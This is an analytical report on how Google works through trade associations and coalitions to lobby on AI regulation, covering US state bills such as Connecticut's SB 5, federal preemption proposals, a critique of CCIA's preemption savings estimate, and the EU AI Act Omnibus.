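# Google's AI lobbying through trade associations and industry coalitions

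## The seven groups and Google's place in them

Google, which builds the Gemini AI models, sends its own lobbyists to legislators and officials to influence AI law. It also pays trade associations, which member companies fund to lobby, testify and sue in their shared interest. Members pay regular dues, and the amounts are mostly not public.

The seven groups are NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance (BSA). They campaign on AI rules in the US states, Congress and the European Union, and people who deal with them disagree about how far they speak for Google. Google belongs to all of them except BSA, which makes BSA a useful comparison, because when it asks for the same thing as the others, Google's membership cannot fully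 explain their position.

### What a company gets from an association

Google could do most of this lobbying alone. Issue One counted 111 federal lobbyists working for Alphabet, Google's parent company, between April and June 2026, compared with 86 for Meta (*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026).

Associations spread the cost of lobbying among their members. Lynette Spillman, a sociologist who wrote a book on trade associations, told Pluribus News that membership is cheap enough for a big corporation to join any number of them "as a sort of insurance policy" (*How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses*, about late 2024). She also said nobody has firm evidence that associations generally raise their members' profits directly.

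An association also lets its members lobby together. TechNet represents nearly 90 companies, some of them small, when it talks to legislators. Several associations can also divide the work among themselves, an arrangement that Matthew Schruers, who runs CCIA, described to Pluribus News as "a bit of zone defense".

Lobbying through associations also distances companies from unpopular positions. Maggie O'Neil, a Maine legislator whose data privacy bill failed after a broad business coalition fought it, said she very rarely heard directly from Facebook, Google or Amazon, and that organisations lobbied on their behalf. Tech Oversight's *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023) repeats Wired magazine's description of TechNet as a "political shield" for its members. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and was writing about Amazon, so O'Neil's first-hand account is better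 evidence, though her bill concerned privacy, not AI.

Many of the groups' requests concern which level of government writes the rules. *Preemption* means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. *Floor preemption* is a federal minimum standard that leaves stronger state laws in force. A *veto request* is a letter asking a governor to reject a bill that the legislature has passed.

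### Profiles

| Group | Founded | Main arenas | Declared leaning | Other large AI companies | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | 2001 | States, Congress, courts | Limited government | Amazon, Meta | Member |
| CCIA | 1972 | States, Congress, courts, Brussels, UK | None | Amazon, Apple | Member, with a board seat |
| TechNet | 1997 | All 50 states, Congress | Bipartisan | Amazon, Apple, Meta | Member, with an Executive Council seat |
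| Chamber of Progress | 2020 | States, Congress | Center-left | Amazon, Meta (founding backers) | Member; companies get no board seats |
| ITI | 1916 | Governments worldwide, technical standards | None | Amazon, Apple, Intel | Member |
| US Chamber of Commerce | 1912 | Congress, for all industries | None | IBM, Meta, Microsoft | Member, without a board seat |
| BSA | 1988 | Congress, Europe, Asia | None | IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | Not a member |

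NetChoice stands out for its lawsuits. Its general counsel, Bartlett Cleland, named Google, Amazon and Meta among its members in the *Cleland Declaration* (2026), a statement for a case against a California law. NetChoice's *About Us* describes suits over internet sales taxes and later challenges, brought with CCIA, to Florida and Texas laws on how platforms moderate content. States have kept passing social media laws over the industry's objections, and NetChoice has persuaded courts to block many of them.

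CCIA has its own litigation centre, a state policy unit, and offices in Brussels and the United Kingdom, a wider spread than NetChoice's. TechNet lobbies in every state, and Axios' *TechNet taps Zoom COO to lead board* (2025) lists Meta, Google and Amazon among the companies it represents. ITI, the oldest technology group in the table, works more on trade, technical standards and data privacy than on consumer products. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) names Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel as ITI members. Unlike these groups, the US Chamber represents technology companies alongside insurers, oil producers and beer distributors.

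A group's political leaning affects its arguments more than which bills it opposes. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, calls himself "a pro-tech Democrat". He told Pluribus News that his group, like others, spends much of its time fighting unfavorable bills, but uses arguments that progressives are more likely to accept, such as that a tax on deliveries falls hardest on the poor. NetChoice appeals to free enterprise and free expression. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, said that whatever their branding, the groups were "rowing in the same direction". David Edmonson, who directs TechNet's state lobbying, used the same metaphor approvingly but added that each group has its own priorities.

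### Google's list of memberships

Google publishes a list of the organizations it pays, titled *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*. The 2025 edition has more than 300 entries, including CCIA, Chamber of Progress, ITI, NetChoice, TechNet and the US Chamber, as well as the Rotary Club of San Bruno. It does not give amounts, so readers cannot compare what Google pays each organization.

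A group's presence on the list also does not mean that Google agrees with it. The list includes the American Civil Liberties Union, the digital rights groups Access Now and Public Knowledge, the libertarian Cato Institute, and the liberal Center for American Progress. No company could share the views of all of them, and Google says that listing a group does not mean endorsing its whole agenda.

Besides the six associations, Google funds the AI Infrastructure Coalition, the Center for AI Progress, the Data Center Coalition, the Frontier Model Forum and many state chambers of commerce, including California's and Colorado's. Some of these groups lobby on the same bills, which makes it harder to trace an outcome to a particular payment.

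Google is not a member of the Business Software Alliance (BSA). BSA's absence from Google's own list would prove little by itself, because Google lists only the organisations that receive "the most substantial contributions" from its US policy team. But Google is also absent from the 44 member companies that BSA names in a letter of July 10, 2026 to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee (Business Software Alliance, 2026). Those members include OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce and the Canadian model developer Cohere. BSA nevertheless asks Congress in the letter for a national AI standard that would preempt corresponding state requirements, and for safety rules on frontier models (the most capable AI models) that target only material national security risks.

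### Who runs the groups

Google has people in the leadership of CCIA and TechNet. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists Rachel Wolbers of Google alongside Jennifer Kuhn of Apple and Daniel O'Connor of Amazon, who is vice chairman. The chairman, Edward Black, is CCIA's former chief executive.

Google's representative at TechNet is more senior. TechNet's *Executive Councils* lists Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs. A TechNet announcement of a new council chair, apparently from 2026, names ten council members, including Walker and Amazon's David Zapolsky, and mentions elections and two-year terms. According to Google's *Transparency*, a policy page last updated in February 2026, the company's head of government affairs works directly with Walker, who reports to the chief executive. When Walker joined the council, TechNet quoted him on working with leaders who were "helping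 advocate for policies that advance innovation". The seat gives Google's most senior policy executive regular access to TechNet's leadership, and he is almost certainly aware of its larger campaigns, but one seat in about ten does not give Google control of the council.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had more than 80 directors in August 2026, none of them from Google. The board included Meta's chief privacy officer, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, and the chief legal officers of IBM and the data company Databricks. Google's rivals therefore have a more visible advantage at the Chamber than at any of the other five associations Google pays.

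NetChoice and Chamber of Progress keep member companies further from decisions, at least formally. Both told Pluribus News, in the article from about late 2024, that members have no vote on the positions they take. Chamber of Progress's launch announcement of March 29, 2021, which PYMNTS reported, said that no partner company had a board seat or a vote on policy. *Chamber of Progress*, a later, undated profile in National Law Review, says that they have no veto either. NetChoice's tax return for 2023 names two directors, Jonathan Zuck and Chris Cox. Cox wrote Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for much of what their users post, and received $241,656 from NetChoice that year.

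The groups themselves are the source for these rules. A member barred from voting can still telephone the group's president or stop paying.

Google had no seat on the board of Chamber of Progress, but the group's founder and at least one of its directors had worked for the company. Kovacevich was a Google executive before founding the group, a connection Axios put in its headline, *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). Marvin Ammori, one of the first board members, had been a legal adviser to Google, as well as to Apple and Dropbox. Their contacts and some of their assumptions probably came from that work, but this is not evidence that anyone at Google gave instructions.

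### What the public can see of the money

US lobbying disclosures come in separate pieces that are hard to combine. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations and hired firms that lobby the federal government file quarterly reports giving a total rounded to the nearest $10,000, the subjects, the names of the lobbyists and the bodies they contacted. They do not have to state their position. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which the company signed on July 20, lists the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the GAIN AI Act, the American Leadership in AI Act and dozens of other bills. It does not show whether Google supports or opposes any of them, so readers cannot use it to check whether Google and its associations want the same thing.

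For April to June 2026, Issue One put Alphabet's federal lobbying at $5.3 million, TechNet's at $440,000 and NetChoice's at $60,000. In its *2nd Quarter* (2026) report, the outside firm S-3 Group declared the same amount in income from NetChoice for work on antitrust, children's privacy, Section 230 and AI. These sums leave out state lobbying and lawsuits, where NetChoice does much of its work, so they alone don't show how active it is compared with Google.

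Google's own total is incomplete in another way. According to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025), the company moved its in-house lobbyists into a subsidiary, Google Client Services LLC, in early 2020. Senior executives do not work for the subsidiary, so the reports no longer included the cost of their lobbying, and declared spending fell by millions of dollars. Google called the change technical and said that its reporting complies fully with the law and matches that of other companies. It attributed the fall partly to the pandemic and a reorganisation of its government affairs staff.

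Nonprofit tax returns, known as Form 990, show far larger sums. They list an association's revenue, spending and executive pay, but the public versions do not name the companies behind the contributions. ProPublica's *Netchoice*, a digest of the group's returns, lists revenue of $1.5 million in 2018, $34.1 million in 2022 and $15.3 million in 2023. Contributions made up nearly all of the 2023 revenue. CCIA's revenue varied even more. ProPublica's *Computer And Communications Industry Association* shows it rising from $13.2 million in 2021 to $84.1 million in 2022, then falling to $18.9 million in 2023. CCIA spent $83.2 million in 2022, nearly all of that year's revenue. The figures do not show who paid for the very large campaign that year. For 2024, a machine-written summary in Impala's *Computer and Communications Industry Association* gives revenue of about $24 million.

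Chamber of Progress is smaller, with 2024 revenue of $9.68 million according to ProPublica's *Chamber Of Progress*. Another machine-written summary, in Impala's *Chamber of Progress*, attributes $1.6 million of that to an undisclosed source. If that is right, a single payer supplied about a sixth of the group's income. The US Chamber is far larger, with 2024 revenue of $225.8 million according to Impala's *Chamber of Commerce of the USA*. Google would have to pay the US Chamber far more in dues than it would pay Chamber of Progress to have the same influence.

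State filings add some detail. The State of Wisconsin's *NetChoice* entry lists the group's lobbyists and its general interests, which include data centres, privacy and content moderation but not AI by name. Washington State requires annual reports from any employer of registered lobbyists, even for years without activity. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)* entry gives the group's address as suite 300 at 25 Massachusetts Avenue in Washington, DC, and Google's federal report gives the ninth floor of the same building. The shared building shows that the two organisations work close to each other, but it does not prove that either directs the other.

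### Google's ban on "political expenditures"

On its *Transparency* page, Google forbids trade associations and other tax-exempt groups to use its payments for "political expenditures". It sends a letter setting out the ban with every payment. Google reviews its memberships annually and reserves the right to end all payments to a group that breaks the rule. A committee of independent directors oversees the policy.

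Whether the ban covers lobbying depends on the word "expenditures", which Google does not define. Elsewhere on the page, Google uses the word in connection with elections, as when it says it has not funded independent campaigns for or against candidates, and it discusses lobbying under a separate heading. The ban most likely means that an association may not spend Google's money on helping or defeating candidates, but may spend it on lobbying. A ban on lobbying would be odd, since lobbying is a large part of what members pay these groups to do. However, in describing the directors' role, Google refers to a ban on "political activities", a looser phrase that could cover more. Even so, nothing in the published policy clearly stops an association from using Google's dues to pay for a veto request against an AI bill.

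## Campaigns against state AI laws and for a single federal standard

Trade associations usually start opposing a state bill in committee, where their staff testify against it. They may also sign joint letters with other business groups and ask for amendments. If the legislature passes the bill, they ask the governor to veto it, and if the governor signs it, they can sue. Three associations that Google pays opposed Connecticut's SB 5 in 2026, and two of them took their opposition to the governor.

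### Connecticut's SB 5

SB 5, titled "An Act Concerning Online Safety", is mostly about AI. It requires employers to tell workers and job applicants when AI is a "substantial factor" in a decision about them, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*. Companion chatbots, which mimic human company, must remind users that they are talking to a machine and refer people in distress to crisis services. The bill protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. It also sets up a state AI Academy and a "sandbox" in which companies can test AI systems without fear of enforcement. Legislators later added social media rules that Governor Ned Lamont had requested, including warning labels.

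In a letter for the committee hearing on March 4, CCIA (2026) objected first to the definitions. It argued that terms such as "frontier developer" and "artificial intelligence companion" could cover customer service chatbots, office software and wellness apps, and that companies unsure of their duties would remove features or leave the state. It had more specific complaints too:

- The bill gave companies no objective way to show that they had "reasonably" determined a user was an adult, so they would have to collect identity documents or other sensitive data.
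- A duty to detect signs of suicidal thinking could push companies into continuous monitoring of conversations.
- Users would learn to ignore hourly reminders that they were talking to a machine, as they ignore cookie notices.
- The bill required "marked and detectable" AI-generated content without defining either word.

CCIA also argued that consumer protection and civil rights law already covered many of the harms, and that detailed rules go out of date. For example, it said that if a law had required two-factor authentication a few years ago, it might have blocked passkeys, a newer and safer method.

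The complaints about wording are stronger than the complaint about scope. Developers need to know whether a hidden digital mark is enough or whether users must see a label. But the final bill's frontier rules applied only above 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no maker of an ordinary customer service tool would approach. The monitoring objection is weaker than it looks because a chatbot already processes every message to answer it, although a company might have to keep more records to prove compliance.

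NetChoice and Chamber of Progress also testified against the bill. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) summarizes their testimony. Like CCIA, both groups called definitions or standards in the bill too broad or vague and warned about age checks. Chamber of Progress added that watermarking technology was too immature to require by law. NetChoice wanted the committee to keep only the workforce programs.

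Senator James Maroney, the bill's main author, told Pluribus News that it dealt mostly with transparency and disclosure, and that many of its requirements came from existing law. He thought this overlap made the bill modest, while the associations considered it redundant. He also rejected the advice to wait for Congress. When the Senate passed the bill on April 21, he said, "We can no longer wait for DC to act" (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms*, 2026).

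Another trade group, the Consumer Technology Association, made the request for amendments on April 29, asking a House leader to narrow the bill and align it with "emerging national standards" (CTA, 2026). The House passed the bill by 131 votes to 17.

In its veto request of May 6, NetChoice (2026) welcomed the AI Academy but called the main rules unconstitutional, duplicative and likely to clash with a future federal law. It argued that existing law was enough, citing a memorandum by Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, on how current statutes apply to AI. But Tong had helped write SB 5, according to *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026), so he evidently did not think existing law was enough. NetChoice also argued that large technology companies can afford lawyers for fifty different regimes while small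 businesses cannot. If so, differing state laws hurt Google less than they hurt most of the companies NetChoice was speaking for. NetChoice noted under the signature that its views are not necessarily those of all its members.

CCIA sent its own veto request on May 7. Lamont signed the bill on May 27, the date Mondaq gives.

The associations had reason to expect better from Lamont, who had made their argument himself. In 2025 he said he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", Government Technology reported. His veto threats in 2024 and 2025 had stopped Maroney's broader bills, which covered AI discrimination in employment, healthcare and housing. For 2026 Maroney narrowed the discrimination rules to employment and included parts of Lamont's own AI bill. At the request of the governor's office, he also dropped a requirement that employers explain the reasons for adverse decisions.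 Although the associations lost the final vote, the law is much narrower than the bill they first opposed. Lamont's doubts were a major reason for that, but it is hard to know how far the associations had influenced him.

NetChoice had warned Lamont about lawsuits, citing permanent injunctions it had won against age-check laws in Arkansas, Louisiana and Ohio. It does not appear to have sued over SB 5 by early December 2026. It has sued over similar social media warning labels in Minnesota and, on November 13, in New York. In *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) accused the state of making websites "act as its mouthpieces". A court had already blocked a comparable Colorado measure, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. These cases threaten SB 5's warning labels much more than its rules on hiring or frontier models, which raise different constitutional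 questions.

### California, New York, Illinois and Colorado

California had the first big fight over frontier models. According to Legal Dive, the 2024 bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop or needed very large computing resources. It would have required their developers to test for serious risks and limit them. Google, TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Fortune (2024), he called it too broad and wanted a future bill to focus on AI used for critical decisions or in other high-risk settings. But he accepted that California might need its own law, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

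In October 2025 Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have required employers to notify workers about automated decision systems used at work and barred employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline someone. The California Chamber of Commerce, which Google lists among its memberships, welcomed the veto and thanked the governor for hearing "a broad, diverse coalition" (CalChamber, 2025). Seven months later, Connecticut enacted its own disclosure rules for AI in employment.

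New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. NetChoice was among its opponents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the California law. This weakens part of the argument that state laws will become a patchwork, since it shows that states sometimes copy each other.

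Illinois went further in 2026. In June, CCIA (2026) asked for a veto of the state's SB 315. It recommended Virginia's approach, which was to impose no requirements until the state had studied whether independent organizations could verify AI systems and whether usable measures of risk exist. In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed an Illinois AI law, very probably the same bill. Connecticut's Senate leaders welcomed the law as tough and "industry-supported" (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law*, 2026). If it was SB 315, CCIA was opposing a bill that at least some AI companies backed.

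Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was broader than any of these frontier laws. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado postponed the law before it could take effect, then replaced it in 2026 with SB26-189. In its Connecticut letter, written before that replacement, NetChoice cited Colorado's discrimination rules as an example of the obligations companies would have to meet at the same time.

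The US Chamber of Commerce opposed a separate Colorado bill that spring, HB26-1210, on automated pricing and pay. In *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis*, Richards (2026) told the governor that the bill would cover "commonplace, beneficial" tools. The Chamber's objection closely matched CCIA's in Connecticut. Associations can reuse an argument about broad definitions against almost any bill, so the similarity is weak evidence that one company supplied the argument to both.

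### From a moratorium to a federal floor

Fighting state bills one at a time is slow, and the associations have kept losing. A federal law could block many of them at once. The most ambitious attempt was a moratorium that Republicans in Congress added to a budget bill in 2025. It would have barred states from making or enforcing AI laws for ten years.

Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the Senate version of the moratorium so that states that kept regulating AI would risk losing money from BEAD, the federal program that funds broadband networks. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that Google also funds, argued that the text still amounted to a blanket ban and probably endangered the whole $42.5 billion program, not just the $500 million the bill added. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) warned that the plan would damage public trust in AI. On July 1, 2025, the Senate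 voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

By December the US Chamber was backing other routes to a moratorium, through the annual defense bill or an executive order, S&P Global (2025) reported. President Trump signed an order on December 11. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the order's two main tools: a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a bar on some BEAD funds for states with "onerous" AI laws.

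An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, but it gave the associations an argument to use in the states. NetChoice told Lamont that the task force might target Connecticut and that businesses might waste money complying with a law that would not last. Maroney replied that Connecticut was already a target because people saw it as a Democratic state.

In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress enact a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matthew Schruers, welcomed the urgency but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". CCIA evidently wanted federal regulation to be light as well as uniform.

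On June 4 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft bill. It would have required large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year and barred states from passing new AI regulations for three years. Jason Oxman, who runs ITI, praised the draft and offered to work with Congress "to advance preemptive federal AI legislation". The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the draft "strips states of their authority to respond to real harms".

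The two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. SB 5's chatbot and employment rules fall outside those areas, so the bill would have left much of the patchwork of state laws in place. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in support.

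On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that switches to floor preemption. This removes most of the benefit for the associations, because a company would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

Trahan had not published the full text by November 29, and the bill's prospects also depend on the Democratic House majority that takes office in January 2027. CCIA maintained its position. On December 1, it released a survey of that year's state AI bills. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026) quoted CCIA's state policy director, Megan Stokes, calling a "consistent national approach" essential.

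### The trip to Austin

A few days before the June draft appeared, a dozen congressional aides spent three days in Austin, Texas, meeting executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI. The legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who help lead the House Democrats' AI task force, also went, as did an aide to the Republican whip, Tom Emmer.

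The ITI Institute, a nonprofit whose parent is ITI, sponsored the trip. Google was a host and is a paying member of ITI, but that does not establish that Google paid for the aides' travel.

The Austin trip probably influenced the draft bill less than its timing suggests. The aides returned four days before Obernolte and Trahan unveiled the draft, but it was 269 pages long, so most of the text must have existed before the trip. ITI's members still got three days with people who would handle the bill afterwards, which is valuable even if the trip changed nothing in the draft.

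### Do differing state laws cost too much?

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the gain at no more than $269 billion.

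| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra AI adoption due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | About $3.2 trillion |
| Extra federal tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | About $600 billion |

The smaller part of the estimate concerns federal contracts for consultants, accountants and other professional services, on which the government will spend about $1.3 trillion over ten years. Wagener multiplies a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI by an assumed 20% increase in adoption from preemption. The result is 3%, or $39 billion of the $1.3 trillion. The government would save the full amount only if contractors passed on all of their lower costs.

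The tax revenue makes up more than nine-tenths of the total, and the method for estimating it is much worse. Wagener starts from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He spreads that gain over the decade and multiplies it by 17.3%, the usual ratio of federal taxes to GDP, to get $561 billion. But Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, not of preemption. Wagener's table labels the economy with the AI gain "with federal preemption" and compares it with an official baseline that has none of the gain, so he in effect assumes that AI will add nothing to growth before 2036 if states keep their laws.

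In the text, he makes a weaker claim, that fragmented rules would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten years. He offers no evidence even for that, only reasons why adoption might slow: vendors would spend time on state-specific features, each state would become a smaller market, and legal risk would rise. These reasons are plausible, but we can't tell from them how large the slowdown would be.

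If Penn Wharton's forecast describes growth without preemption, and preemption increases that growth by Wagener's own 20%, the extra tax revenue is about $112 billion. Adding the contract savings brings the total to roughly $150 billion, a quarter of the published figure. This estimate still depends on the 20%, for which there is no source.

Wagener's estimate rose from $269 billion to $600 billion because he replaced a flat gain of $120 billion a year with one that grows to $659 billion a year by 2035, which raised the tax figure. The increase did not come from new evidence about state laws, and his estimate of the contract savings fell. He describes the result as conservative because Penn Wharton's forecast of AI's benefits was the lowest of the four he compared, but it is not conservative to credit all of those benefits to preemption.

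CCIA also counted 1,134 state bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, in a tally that stops in July. Texas enacted the most, 12, followed by Utah and North Dakota with ten each, so the patchwork does not come only from Democratic states. Conflicts between the laws would make them expensive to follow together, but the tally does not show how many of the 131 conflict.

Critics of preemption have mostly answered with a different argument, that state laws protect people while Congress does nothing. CCIA's calculation includes the costs of state laws but none of their benefits, so it would count a rule that prevented hiring discrimination or a suicide only as a drag on growth. Compliance costs are surely real, especially for small companies, but the $600 billion figure is not a credible measure of them.

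### BSA's version of preemption

BSA, the only one of these groups that Google does not belong to, gives more detail than the others on what should replace the state laws. BSA's *US* (2026), a summary of its July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, calls for "role-based" rules, which give different duties to companies that develop AI and companies that use it. Colorado's 2024 law divided duties in much the same way, so BSA objects partly to states making the rules, not only to what the rules contain.

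BSA also recommends that federal law include machine-readable standards for identifying the origin of content. In Connecticut, Chamber of Progress had called a watermarking requirement premature, and CCIA had complained that its terms were undefined, a problem that a common technical standard would address.

BSA's members have their own reason to want preemption, because companies that sell the same software in every state would rather follow one set of rules.

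## Campaigns on the EU AI Act

In the United States, the associations want a single federal law to replace the many state laws. The EU already has a single law for all its member states, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In Brussels, the associations therefore lobby over what the Act requires and how soon companies must comply.

Three sets of duties under the Act are in dispute. The first applies to suppliers of high-risk systems, meaning AI used in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring or credit, or built into certain regulated products, such as machinery. These suppliers must manage the risks of their systems and meet requirements on accuracy and transparency. The second applies to developers of general-purpose models, such as Google's Gemini, who must, among other things, publish summaries of their training content and comply with EU copyright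 law. They can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. The third, in Article 50, requires suppliers of generative AI to make its output "marked and detectable" and requires some businesses that use generative AI to label what they publish.

### Google's groups in Brussels

CCIA Europe, CCIA's Brussels office, has campaigned on all three. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that criticizes large technology companies, names Google and Meta as CCIA members. CCIA Europe publishes position papers and brings officials and companies together, as it did in June 2026 at a roundtable on AI and copyright. It also lobbies national politicians. The entry *Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe)* in Ireland's lobbying register, Lobbying.ie, records a meeting with the member of parliament James Geoghegan about changes to the AI Act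 and compliance timelines.

Google belongs to at least two other Brussels groups. DOT Europe has listed it among 21 internet companies it represents, and DOT Europe's *Annual report 2024* names Google's Karen Massin as a vice-president. DigitalEurope is much broader, with 43 national associations and 120 companies from industries such as manufacturing, healthcare and energy. Its members include all the big technology companies, according to *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying. ITI also lobbies in Brussels, as does BSA, of which Google is not a member.

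### The campaign for delay

On June 26, 2025, five weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began, CCIA Europe asked European leaders to halt the Act's implementation until the missing standards and guidance were ready. Stieffatre reported in *AI Act* that the idea already had support in Poland, the Czech Republic and Germany. A week after CCIA Europe's request, 46 chief executives from a group calling itself the European "AI Champions" also asked the EU to "stop the clock", according to *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025).

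The general-purpose duties took effect on August 2 anyway. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* reported that in October the Commission still said it was not considering a pause. But on November 19 it proposed the AI Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that would delay the high-risk duties by up to 16 months. They would apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The Commission could bring the dates forward if it decided that companies had the standards and guidance they needed. Companies would then have six months to comply for listed uses and 12 months for products.

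CCIA Europe welcomed the delay but wanted further changes. Its *Digital Omnibus* (2025) criticized the Commission for not raising the computing threshold above which a general-purpose model counts as a "systemic risk", and for not limiting the reach of the Act's copyright provisions outside the EU. Both issues matter to developers of large models, including Google. *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), the group's January position paper on the Omnibus, concentrates on deadlines, labeling, enforcement and paperwork, and includes neither issue in its eight recommendations.

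One of the eight would have helped Google directly. The Commission had proposed simpler documentation, simpler quality management and adapted penalties for small and medium-sized companies, and CCIA Europe wanted the same for companies of any size. It argued that the risk of an AI system depends on what the system does, not on who supplies it. This is a good reason to hold small companies to the same safety standards as large ones, but a weaker reason to simplify paperwork for large companies, which have more staff to do it.

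DigitalEurope disagreed with CCIA Europe about tactics. In February, DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026) asked for a separate law containing only the delay. It warned that legislators would otherwise rush the whole package through to meet the August deadline without fixing the Act's other problems. CCIA Europe suggested splitting the proposal only if negotiations dragged on.

In March, two committees of the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position. According to CCIA Europe's statement that day, *AI Omnibus*, Parliament and the member states already agreed on delays until December 2027 and August 2028. Negotiators moved quickly, much as DigitalEurope had predicted, and settled the final text in May. CCIA Europe complained of "minimal improvements" beyond the delay.

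### What CCIA Europe asked for and got

| Subject | CCIA Europe's request, January 2026 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Deal, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | The same dates, with a power to bring them forward | Delay to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Marking and labeling AI content | 12 months' grace for new and existing systems | Six months' grace, for marking by existing systems only | No 12-month grace period |
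| Registering systems that suppliers judge not to be high-risk | No request to end it | End registration | Registration stays |

The delay was the only part of the deal that CCIA Europe welcomed. In its second statement titled *AI Omnibus*, the association called the delay "the bare minimum" because the technical standards were still missing. The delay most helps companies that supply AI for uses such as hiring and lending. It helps Google much less as the developer of Gemini, because the duties for general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025.

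CCIA Europe reasonably complained that companies would have little time to build what the Commission's labeling guidance described. The guidance and a separate code of practice on labeling were due at about the same time as the labeling duties, in August 2026. CCIA Europe had also asked the EU to postpone the marking of AI-written text until effective methods existed, and to exempt computer code permanently because marks could stop it working properly. The negotiators refused a 12-month grace period, a clear defeat for CCIA Europe, which had repeated its request for one in March.

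The outcome on registration was less clearly a defeat for CCIA Europe. Under the Act, a supplier whose system falls in a sensitive area can avoid the high-risk duties by deciding that the system poses no significant risk, but must still enter it in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement. CCIA Europe's January paper urged legislators to keep two other parts of the proposal, on staff training and on data for correcting bias, but did not mention registration. CCIA Europe cited registration as a missed opportunity only after the deal. DigitalEurope and DOT Europe had asked for the requirement to be dropped.

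### Does the Commission's proposal mirror industry demands?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that the Commission's proposals closely mirror what the large technology companies wanted. They compare passages of the proposed law with quotations from companies' and associations' lobbying papers. They cover data protection law as well as the AI Act, on which they make three main comparisons.

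The closest match concerns sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health. The Act allowed suppliers to use such data to find and correct bias, but only in high-risk systems. Google asked the Commission to extend the permission to "all AI systems and general purpose AI models", and ITI made almost the same request. The Commission proposed extending it to all AI systems and models, which CCIA Europe called "fundamental". But DigitalEurope, which Google belongs to, criticized the new article for keeping a rigid checklist of safeguards.

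DigitalEurope had asked the EU to abolish the registration requirement and the databases. DOT Europe wanted to exempt only systems that suppliers could justify as posing no significant risk, which is what the Commission proposed. The Commission's proposal matched the associations' requests less closely on delay. CCIA and DigitalEurope wanted at least 12 months after the necessary standards or guidance became available, while the proposal could have left some companies with six. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also quote Meta asking for a pause, but they quote no such request from Google.

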